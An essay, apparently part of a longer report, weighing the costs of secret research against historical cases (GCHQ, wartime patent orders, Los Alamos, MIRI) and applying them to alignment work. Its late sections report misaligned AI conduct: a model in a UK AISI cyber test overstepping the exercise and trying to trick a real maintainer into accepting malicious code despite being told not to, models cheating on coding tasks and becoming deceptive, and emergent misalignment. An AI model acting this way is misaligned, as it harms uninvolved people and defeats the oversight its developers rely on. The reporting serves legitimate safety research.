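In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that two people could, in principle, send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. For more than three years, neither he nor his colleagues could find a practical way to do it. Then Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined the agency, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a different method that lets two people create a shared key over an open line.

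Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had independently begun working on the same problem in 1974. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA.

The other case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by tracking how small differences between messages affect their encrypted versions. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which also knew of the attack, they kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and presented it publicly in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, described this history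 in 1994.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 (Ellis) | 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 6 years |
| RSA method | 1973 (Cocks) | 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | About 4 years |
| Key exchange over an open line | 1974 (Williamson) | 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier (IBM and the NSA) | 1990 (Biham and Shamir) | At least 16 years |

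These leads are not a random sample. Historians know about them because somebody else made the same discovery and the original group later admitted that it had been first. A secret that nobody has rediscovered could have a much longer lead, and agencies may not want to reveal it.

GCHQ gained little from being first. The calculations were slow and expensive on the computers of the time, and the agency made little practical use of public-key cryptography before academics published the idea. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message. Signatures do not appear in the early papers that GCHQ released. Companies and researchers then built on the published work until it protected much of the world's online commerce. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until 1997, about 20 years after academics had caught up.

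Cocks's quick success also shows that a closed group can be slow to solve a problem even when its members are excellent. The missing step required number theory, and for three years nobody with that background had happened to try it. In an open field, anyone who knew number theory could have worked on the problem, inside the group or outside it.

The secrecy around differential cryptanalysis did more good. The designers strengthened DES against the attack, which gave millions of people better protection, and the NSA kept a technique it could use on other ciphers. But designers elsewhere did not know to defend against it. FEAL, a cipher that Japanese researchers introduced in 1987, turned out to be very weak against differential attacks. The secrecy also damaged trust in DES. IBM and the NSA would not explain some of the design choices that had made the cipher stronger, and critics suspected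 for years that the agency had hidden a weakness in them.

An alignment group could copy the useful part of this arrangement by building a safeguard into a widely used model while withholding the attack it prevents. People who used that model would be safer, but developers who had never heard of the attack would not. Outsiders would also have to trust the group that the secret was protective, and DES shows that even experts cannot always tell a protective secret from a harmful one.

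How long a lead lasts depends heavily on how many other groups are looking for the same result. Suppose each outside group has a 2% chance per year of finding a secret result, independently of the others. The secret then has about a 60% chance of lasting five years if five groups are searching, but less than a 1% chance if 50 are. Few people outside governments studied cryptography in the early 1970s, which helps explain why a modest GCHQ team could stay ahead for several years.

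### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into the two primes multiplied to make it. Researchers test factoring methods on published challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's AI coding agent, Devin. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits using Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

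From the timing, this looks like a classic multiple discovery. Nobody had broken the record for more than six years, and then two people did so within weeks of each other once both had access to the same kind of tool. If Weis did not rely on Lu's work, Lu would have gained only 16 days by hiding it.

But both results used mathematics that had been public for decades, and the new work was mostly engineering, so neither was a secret that somebody else had to rediscover. The long gap may also mean that few people thought another record was worth the effort. Once agents made the engineering easy, it took much less interest to produce one.

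Factoring also suits AI agents because anyone can check an answer by multiplying two numbers. A group's lead over its rivals is likely to shrink fastest for results like this, where the rivals know what they are looking for and can check by computer whether they have found it. By contrast, rivals may not know that there is a new way of thinking about alignment to find, and an agent that came across the right idea might not recognise it.

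AI could lengthen some leads. Cheap agents shorten leads when everyone has access to similar ones, as Lu and Weis did, but a company that keeps its strongest model to itself could make discoveries that others can't repeat until their own models catch up. If companies delay announcing their best capabilities by three to nine months, as Kokotajlo guessed, other groups would compete with weaker tools during that time, no matter how many groups there were.

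## What happens to research when results are kept secret

Four natural experiments help show how secrecy harms research. In each, a war, a government order or a company's terms limited who could read or use some results but left similar results unrestricted.

### Eleven thousand secret inventions

On July 1, 1940, the US Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. An inventor who received an order had to wait for a patent and had no right of appeal. From 1941 the penalties for disobeying an order included up to two years in prison. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one application in 25, in many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On November 30, 1945, it cancelled nearly all the orders still in force.

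In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) identified 8,475 of these applications from government archives and traced what happened to those that became patents. He left out the atomic bomb patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and these eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Because simply comparing them with open patents would mix the effect of secrecy with that of importance, Gross compared secret patents filed at different times. Most of the secrecy orders ended at the same time, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from mid-1945 for only a few months. If secrecy holds back follow-on work, the early secret patents should have done worse than the late ones, relative to open patents filed in the same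 years.

Among inventors without wartime research contracts, a secret patent from 1940 was 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any citations than one that officials had considered restricting but left open. A secret patent from 1945 was about 6 points more likely to be cited than a comparable open one, as we would expect if the invention was important and stayed secret only briefly. Long secrecy therefore seems to have lowered the chance of any citation by about 13 points. Of all patents by these inventors, 86% received at least one citation.

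Most of the missing citations would have come from patents that other people filed three or four years later. After that the gap faded, so the ideas were not permanently lost to outsiders. Gross found no clear effect of secrecy on a patent's chance of becoming highly cited, which suggests that citations to the most useful inventions recovered once people could see them.

Patent examiners supplied most citations in this period, so a citation means the later invention was closely related, not that its inventor had read the earlier patent. The citation record also begins in 1947, so it misses the earliest follow-on work. As a check, Gross tracked the spread of new technical words from patent titles. Words from secret patents filed in 1940 spread less than words from those filed in 1943 or 1944, which matches the pattern in the citations.

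The orders also made firms less likely to patent in the affected fields after the war. Gross compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications in a field that officials had put under secrecy orders. A firm with all its applications under orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a similar firm with almost none. The gap was about 40 points for firms without research contracts, and some of it lasted until 1960. Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. However, the effect was strongest among small firms, and Gross argues that if firms had only changed how they protected their inventions, large firms would have reacted more.

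Secrecy was only one reason for this retreat. The firms had also lost their patent rights for years, and often the chance to sell their inventions. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. A typical catalogue contained about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed, but the 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none from secret patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. A research group that chooses secrecy and does not depend on selling its results has less reason to leave its field.

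The loss of follow-on work by other firms is better evidence about secrecy, but it does not isolate the effect of secrecy either. Those firms could not read about the inventions, but they also could not buy, examine or license them. A closed research group usually withholds all of this too, so the combined effect may be the relevant one for outsiders.

Gross found no such loss for inventions by firms with government research contracts. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret application to reliable people who needed it for development or manufacturing. This fits the idea that sharing within a limited group preserves much of the benefit of openness. But the government was also the contractors' customer, which may have kept work on their inventions going without any sharing.

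The inventions largely stayed secret, at least in print. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents suddenly became more common in 1945, both in other patents and in the books that Google later scanned. Gross found no such jump for patents that officials had reviewed but left open. Other wartime security rules covered many of the same subjects, so the patent orders may not be the only reason the secrets were kept. Word counts also cannot detect spying, because spies have no reason to publish what they learn.

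Whole fields did not stall, and those with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. They might have grown faster without the orders, but Gross had no comparable fields with which to test this.

### Scientists who lost touch with foreign research

The First World War separated scientists in Britain, France and their allies from those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used the date stamps in Harvard's library to measure how long journals took to arrive. A German chemistry journal that had taken about 26 days before the war took about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Allied scientists then kept most Germans out of international meetings until the mid-1920s.

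The share of citations that went to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, relative to research from the scientists' home country. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists were apparently still willing to cite their enemies but did not know about their recent work.

To measure the effect of this, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930, comparing those whose fields had relied on the best foreign work with those whose fields had relied on the best work from home. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from countries that became the enemy, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'.

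Iaria and colleagues estimated that relying on the most-cited 1% of papers from the enemy side did about twice as much damage as relying on the top 3%. Scientists who had depended on this work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The output of the most productive scientists fell by 5 to 15 times as many papers as that of less productive colleagues, although they had also been publishing more to begin with.

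War disrupts science in other ways, such as by killing students or drawing professors into weapons work, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues controlled for war deaths, left out chemists and compared fields within the same alliance. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate.

Scientists on both sides went on publishing, but their work reached the other side late or not at all, so most of this loss was not caused by deliberate secrecy or property rights. Late journals can't fully explain the loss either, because the delay at Harvard had fallen to about 100 days by the early 1920s, yet the affected scientists had not caught up by 1930. They had also missed conversations and meetings, and had perhaps lost years of progress that were hard to recover.

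Each side lost readers and critics as well as access to the other's research. The comparison was designed to measure the loss of access, because it depends on whose research a field had used. But the fields that read the most German research probably also had the most German colleagues, so the comparison cannot fully separate the loss of access from the loss of readers and critics.

### Results that people could read but not freely use

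In the 1980s scientists learned to engineer mice with particular genetic changes, which made the mice valuable for studying cancer and other diseases. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of the methods, Cre-lox and Onco. Researchers needed a licence to use these mice legally. They had to report their progress to DuPont every year and promise it a share of the revenue from any resulting product.

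In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to relax its terms for academics using its engineered mice. Researchers then needed only to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research on these mice with research on other mice whose terms had not changed. The main comparison group was knock-out mice, in which scientists switch off a chosen gene. The University of Utah had patented that method too, but never enforced the patent.

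Each new kind of mouse has a paper that describes it, and scientists who use the mouse normally cite that paper. An early version of the study found that the agreements raised citations to the affected papers by 20% to 40%, relative to unaffected papers. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before rose by about 38%, while citations by those who had cited it before rose by 13%, which could be due to chance. The new papers also covered a wider range of topics. Murray and colleagues found no sign that the easier terms led people to create fewer new mice.

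Anyone could read the papers that described the mice, but the mice were patented, and scientists had to accept DuPont's price and conditions to use them. A scientist with an odd idea was unlikely to negotiate a licence for an experiment that would probably fail.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied a similar restriction on human genes. The company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to read the complete set of human DNA. In 2001 it stopped with an incomplete draft, which included 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could view Celera's data for free, and academics could use it in non-commercial research, but a company that wanted to sell something based on a gene had to negotiate terms with Celera. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too, and all the restrictions had ended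 by 2003.

By 2009, Celera's genes averaged 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes from the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap existed from the start because the public project deliberately began with genes that doctors already cared about.

To deal with this, Williams measured how research on each gene changed when its restriction ended, and compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier research on a gene didn't predict which group it fell into. Across her tests, Celera's terms reduced later research and products by about 20% to 30%. Years later, the genes that became free in 2003 still seemed to be behind, as if they had lost a full year of research during the extra year under Celera's terms.

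These losses came from contracts and the cost of negotiating them. Companies may also have feared that Celera would patent the genes. Williams did not count the benefits of Celera's involvement, which may have sped up the public project.

The 20% to 30% loss occurred while academics still had some free use of Celera's genes, so it shouldn't be quoted as the effect of secrecy. If Celera had hidden the genes completely, the loss would probably have been larger, though the public project would still have ended the secrecy within two years. In both cases, a moderate obstacle was enough to stop a lot of work, even though everyone could read the results.

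### Who loses when a group closes

All four studies mainly measure what happens to people who lose access to somebody else's results. A closed group imposes this loss on others but does not suffer it, provided that the others keep publishing. Suppose a field has ten equal groups, and each produces a tenth of the results:

| Groups that close | Results an open group can read | Results a closed group can read |
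|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | (none closed) |
| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | (none open) | 10% |

A closed group can always read a little more than an open one, no matter how many other groups close, because it has its own unpublished results as well as everything the open groups publish. The biochemists who lost touch with Germany were in the position of an open group after several of the best other groups had closed. Their loss shows how much an excellent group could harm its field if it stopped publishing, but not how much it would harm itself.

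Iaria and colleagues found that the very best work matters most, which the equal shares in the table don't reflect. If one of the ten groups produces most of the leading results, outsiders lose far more than a tenth of what they need when that group stops sharing its work.

Economists know much less about what a closed group loses. The most relevant test is in Gross's data, because firms under secrecy orders could still read everyone else's open patents. These firms cited their own secret patents just as often after long secrecy as after short secrecy, so they apparently kept building on their own inventions while outsiders could not. But they cited themselves only about 0.3 times per patent, so a moderate loss might not show up. Citation counts also cannot show whether the firms would have had better ideas if outsiders had been able to respond.

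A group that keeps its results secret can lose the work others would have built on them. Suppose a group's discovery would have led outsiders to ten further discoveries within five years, and the group would have used two of them. If it hides the discovery, it never gets to read about those two. The inventions that Gross found missing from other firms are a loss of this kind, although nobody knows how many would have helped the firm that had the original idea.

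A group that keeps its own results secret may also learn less from reading other people's. In 1998 the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson reported that drug companies whose scientists wrote more papers with university researchers were also better at discovering drugs. Papers leave out failed attempts and practical tricks, which people are more willing to share with someone who offers something in return. But the causation could run the other way, since university scientists may prefer to work with companies that are already good at research.

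Secrecy may also make recruiting more expensive. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to young biologists and reported in 2004 that jobs that let them publish paid about a quarter less. If that is right, a closed employer must pay extra for the same person or settle for someone who cares less about publishing. But his sample was small, and a scientist who believes that publishing is dangerous may not need extra pay to give it up.

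The evidence on missed ideas and uncorrected mistakes consists mostly of single cases, such as GCHQ's three-year wait for someone who knew enough number theory. The four natural experiments give good reason to think that secrecy harms outsiders, but none of them compares closed groups with similar groups that published, so they don't show how much secrecy slows a closed group's own work.

### Los Alamos

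People who think closed groups can do great science usually mention Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. It opened in spring 1943 under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and tested a bomb in July 1945. It solved hard problems quickly, and almost nobody outside the project knew what it was doing.

Oppenheimer at first imagined a laboratory of perhaps a hundred scientists, but by 1945 Los Alamos employed more than 2,000 people. The Manhattan Project as a whole, which also produced the uranium and plutonium, had about 125,000 workers at its peak and cost about $2 billion. It had the money and people to try several ways of making the material at once, so it did not have to guess which would work.

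Los Alamos also started from a discovery that scientists had published, checked and explained openly within a few months. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, who had fled Nazi rule, explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting. In March a team in Paris published evidence that each split released more neutrons, which made a chain reaction conceivable. By the end of the year physicists in several countries had written about a hundred papers on the subject.

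The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had asked the Paris team to withhold its results, but it refused. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite could work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite the following year and wrongly concluded that it would not work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's measurement may be the best example of a withheld result that hindered a dangerous rival. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because some German researchers suspected that impurities had spoiled Bothe's measurement.

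By mid-1940, American physicists had agreed to hold back most papers on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

#### Compartments and the colloquium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what their own job required. Many scientists thought this would slow them down. Edward Condon, a physicist Groves had chosen as Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned after about six weeks, largely because of the security rules.

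Oppenheimer won a compromise in which a fence and censored mail separated Los Alamos from the outside world, but its scientists could talk freely to one another. New arrivals heard lectures on everything the project's scientists knew about bomb design. Each week the scientific staff could attend a colloquium on the laboratory's main problems, whether or not these concerned their own work. Groves disliked the colloquium but put up with it.

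In 1944, Los Alamos discovered that its simple design for a plutonium bomb would not work. It had to switch to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. At first only a small group under Seth Neddermeyer had pursued the idea. The mathematician John von Neumann, a visiting consultant, helped persuade the others that it could work, and James Tuck of the British team suggested how to shape the explosion. Los Alamos could call in almost any Allied scientist it needed, which few closed groups can do.

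Compartmentalization did cause trouble elsewhere in the Manhattan Project. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium for the bomb, but most of its workers did not know what they were handling. Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and found them storing uranium in amounts that could have started a chain reaction. Los Alamos insisted that the plant's staff learn enough physics to prevent an accident.

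Richard Feynman told a similar story about young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them. This account relies on Feynman's memory, and the soldiers also found better ways to organise the work, though Feynman believed they did so because they understood its purpose.

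These cases are evidence that secrecy inside a group can slow its work and make it more dangerous. They do not show how much Los Alamos's secrecy toward outsiders hindered its research, because nobody ran a similar open laboratory to compare it with, and nobody could have in wartime.

#### The spies

Spies at Los Alamos passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union despite the secrecy there. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, independently passed on information about it, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied sketches of parts. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet program a year or two.

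All three spies worked on implosion, so strict compartments would still have left them with valuable secrets, though Groves could have blamed the leaks on free discussion inside the laboratory. Better checks on Fuchs, who had belonged to the German Communist Party, might have done more to prevent the leaks than restricting discussion.

The laboratory's leaders did not know that the secret had leaked. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, after American codebreakers had found traces of him in old Soviet messages. A closed group cannot measure how much has leaked, so it may continue to accept the drawbacks of secrecy long after the rival it fears most has the results.

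The secrecy worked against Germany, its original target. In August 1945 British intelligence was holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones, and the recordings show that the news of Hiroshima astonished them. The same precautions failed against the Soviet Union, an ally with well-placed sympathisers inside the project.

### The failures nobody hears about

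Germany's uranium project was also secret, and it failed. It began in 1939 from the same published physics and employed Werner Heisenberg, one of the century's leading theorists. By the end of the war it had built neither a bomb nor a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Rival groups within the project competed for uranium and heavy water, and none of them had enough.

Secrecy was probably not the main reason the German bomb project failed, since Germany had driven out many of its best physicists, spent far less than the United States and suffered heavy bombing. But both projects were secret, so it is hard to credit secrecy for the American success. Los Alamos stood out for its money, its industrial support and an exceptional group of scientists who could talk to one another.

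We know about the German failure because the Allies captured the people and the papers. Most closed failures leave much less behind. In 1953 the Central Intelligence Agency began MKULTRA, a secret programme to find drugs and other methods of controlling people's behaviour. Its researchers gave LSD to people without their knowledge, and the programme never produced a reliable method. In 1973 the agency's director, Richard Helms, ordered his staff to destroy the records. The public knows some of the details only because the staff missed about 20,000 pages stored among financial files.

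Secrecy can make research programmes look much more successful than they were. Suppose that governments run 100 secret programmes and 20 succeed. Successes are hard to hide once someone uses them, so historians learn of 18. Failures can be embarrassing and easy to hide, so historians learn of only eight of the 80. Of the 26 programmes historians know about, 69% succeeded, although the true rate was 20%.

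Nobody knows how many secret projects succeed or fail, and some of both stay hidden. A fair count would need a list of projects made before anyone knew how they would turn out. Gross could study wartime inventions because officials recorded each secrecy order when they issued it, whether or not the invention proved useful. Historians could try the same with declassified budgets, which also include programmes the government never celebrated.

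## Whether these findings apply to alignment research

MIRI announced its closed research programme before anyone knew how it would turn out, and later said publicly that it had not worked, so this case avoids the bias that makes most secret projects poor evidence. It is also the most direct case available, because the research was on alignment.

### What became of MIRI's programme

In 2017, MIRI began a programme to find a practical alternative to gradient descent that would produce capable AI whose reasoning its designers could follow. Gradient descent, the process behind modern AI, repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Nobody designs or fully understands the mechanisms that result.

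At the end of 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to give it most of their effort. He could not tell whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had also lost hope because progress was too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

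Some MIRI staff left, some tried to rescue the original ideas, and others began new experiments. By early 2024 MIRI was prioritizing policy and public communication over research, and seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders thought the alignment field as a whole was very unlikely to succeed in time. Most of that field published its work, so the change of strategy was not a judgment on secrecy.

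Secrecy could have contributed to two of the three possible causes Soares named for the failure, though he did not name secrecy itself. An outside critic might have found a flaw in the theory or suggested a better way to carry out the work. If the problem was too hard, openness would not have saved the project. Outsiders cannot judge which explanation is right because they have not seen the research.

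A single failure is also weak evidence because projects this ambitious usually fail anyway. Suppose you think secrecy is equally likely to halve such a project's chance of success, from 10% to 5%, or to make no difference. One closed project's failure would then raise your probability that secrecy does harm from 50% to only about 51%. The slow progress does not refute Soares's prediction of a "significant net speed-up" either, since an open version might have been slower still.

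MIRI did publish some theory in the same years. In 2020 it highlighted Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents, and infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Neither has become a method for aligning today's models, so MIRI's open work has not clearly succeeded where its closed work failed. The comparison is also unfair, because MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research.

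Lack of money does not explain the failure. MIRI received more than $6 million in 2020, up from just over $5.1 million in 2018, although more than two-thirds of the 2020 total came from one funder, Open Philanthropy. Donors can trust researchers whose work they cannot read, but a group that relies on such trust may depend on very few people.

The review also contains some support for working in isolation. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved into shared houses in rural areas. They reported quicker feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest being to stop focusing on the 2017 programme. So a closed group can recognise that its approach is failing. But this took three years, and outsiders learned that the programme had failed without learning what the researchers had tried. Somebody who wants to build AI without gradient descent today could spend years repeating the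 same work.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers working in the open made one of the best-known recent discoveries about alignment. In February 2025 eight people, led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans, published a finding they called emergent misalignment. They had trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by giving dangerous advice and saying that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

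The researchers then changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code to teach a security class. The assistant's code was the same, but training on these examples did not make the model misbehave on other subjects, so the flawed code could not have been the whole cause. From the original examples, the model seemed to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user.

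The group found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they acquired in training. It had adapted its code examples from work Anthropic researchers published in 2024. Before releasing the paper, the group asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and they rated the actual results as highly surprising.

Other groups soon reproduced the effect, explained part of it and found ways to reduce it:

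| Date | Who | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind | They produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, in up to 40% of answers and in models a tiny fraction of GPT-4o's likely size. They also found a pattern of internal activity that they could remove to suppress most of the misbehaviour. |
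| June 2025 | OpenAI | Its researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o, which they called a "toxic persona", that predicted and controlled the effect. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. |
| October 2025 | Two separate groups, one including Daniel Tan, an author of the original paper | They showed that telling a model to misbehave during training can stop it from misbehaving later, when nobody tells it to. |
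| November 2025 | Anthropic | Its researchers found that models that learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks also became deceptive elsewhere. The October groups' method prevented most of this. |

OpenAI published its explanation less than four months after the original paper, and the tested remedy followed within nine months of that paper. The original group could train GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sells, but could not examine the model's internals. OpenAI had that access but had not reported the effect before outsiders did. Turner and Soligo's group made it possible to study the problem with fewer resources, so people without access to a large model could work on it too.

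This history supports small teams, since eight people made the discovery, but it does not support closed ones. If the group had kept its finding secret, it could have done some of the later work itself with freely available models but could not have examined GPT-4o.

Hiding the February result would probably have delayed the field by months rather than years. Less than two weeks before the paper appeared, researchers at the University of Stuttgart had reported a similar finding, that models they trained to deceive users about one subject also produced more toxic text.

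Emergent misalignment is also an unusually favourable example for advocates of openness. Other researchers could repeat the experiment in days, and the result surprised them enough that they wanted to. It gave capabilities researchers little help, since it mainly showed how to make a model worse. MIRI was trying to replace the foundations of AI, and few people might have read its notes even if it had published them. The two cases differ in too many ways to test the effect of secrecy, but they suggest that secrecy does more harm to experimental findings about existing models than to early theory.

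### Access to models and computing power

A small theory group may need little more than salaries and whiteboards, but groups that study how advanced AI behaves need access to advanced models, and only a few companies have the best ones.

Alignment researchers who want to keep their work secret face a difficulty that earlier inventors did not. A group that trains or questions a model through a company's online service sends its experiments to that company. If the group fears that its ideas will help capabilities research, it is showing them to the people it most wants to keep them from, or at least relying on the company's promise not to look. The group can avoid this by running an openly available model on its own machines, but that model may be too far behind the leading ones to show the behaviour the group wants to study.

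Computing power limits some projects much more than others. Turner and Soligo's smallest models could run on an ordinary computer, so a group of five could do a lot of useful work on emergent misalignment. A group that small could not afford to test whether a safeguard survives the full training of a leading model.

Alignment researchers who join a large company may still lack computing power, because they compete for it with the teams that make the company's products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned the following May and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

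### How outsiders found mistakes

A closed group may find it hardest to replace a way of learning that it is wrong. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which has shown private material to the evaluator METR since at least 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says the company supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report that year.

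Some of the mistakes that outsiders found were simple. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of its staff about whether AI could automate research. METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", and objected to the survey's small sample and vague answer options. It found the report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low, but agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

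Anthropic also found a mistake because it had to prepare material for an outside reader. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting records to send to METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

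In a third example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The reviewers had the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

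Jurkovic and colleagues still thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training justified the same confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. This matters because a company cannot keep relying on its models' weakness as they improve, the way it could rely on good safeguards.

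Even these reviewers had to rely entirely on Anthropic's account, because they saw its internal report but not the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to remove passages from the review or stop its publication. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

For a review published in early November, METR had much more access but could tell readers less. It assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This fear of capability spillover may well be justified, but the redactions also suit a company that wants to protect a commercial lead, and readers cannot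 tell how much each motive contributed.

The conclusions that remained were still useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. One outside group with full access can therefore correct a misleading impression without publishing the evidence, as long as people trust the group.

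These reviews changed how confident readers should be in Anthropic's main conclusion, and why, but none of them overturned it. Because they concern a large company that sells AI, they may overstate the problems of a small nonprofit with no product to defend. But a miscounted answer and an incomplete search are ordinary mistakes, and a smaller group has fewer chances to catch them.

### An outside test and two investigations

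The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a problem that Anthropic's own tests had not revealed. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 attempts, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to trick the maintainer of an unrelated software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

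AISI had made mistakes too. It had deliberately connected the test to the internet and had wrongly told the model that the intended solution was off limits. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not seen this kind of social engineering against real people in any earlier incident or internal test.

AISI and Anthropic then investigated the same records separately but discussed their findings along the way. A few researchers on each side could read everything, and a larger group could read versions without the sensitive details. AISI also agreed to give METR access for another review. This was effectively a limited circle, although its members published their conclusions.

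In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task in a simulation from just before the model submitted its code. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But it carried on attacking in every trial, even after 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

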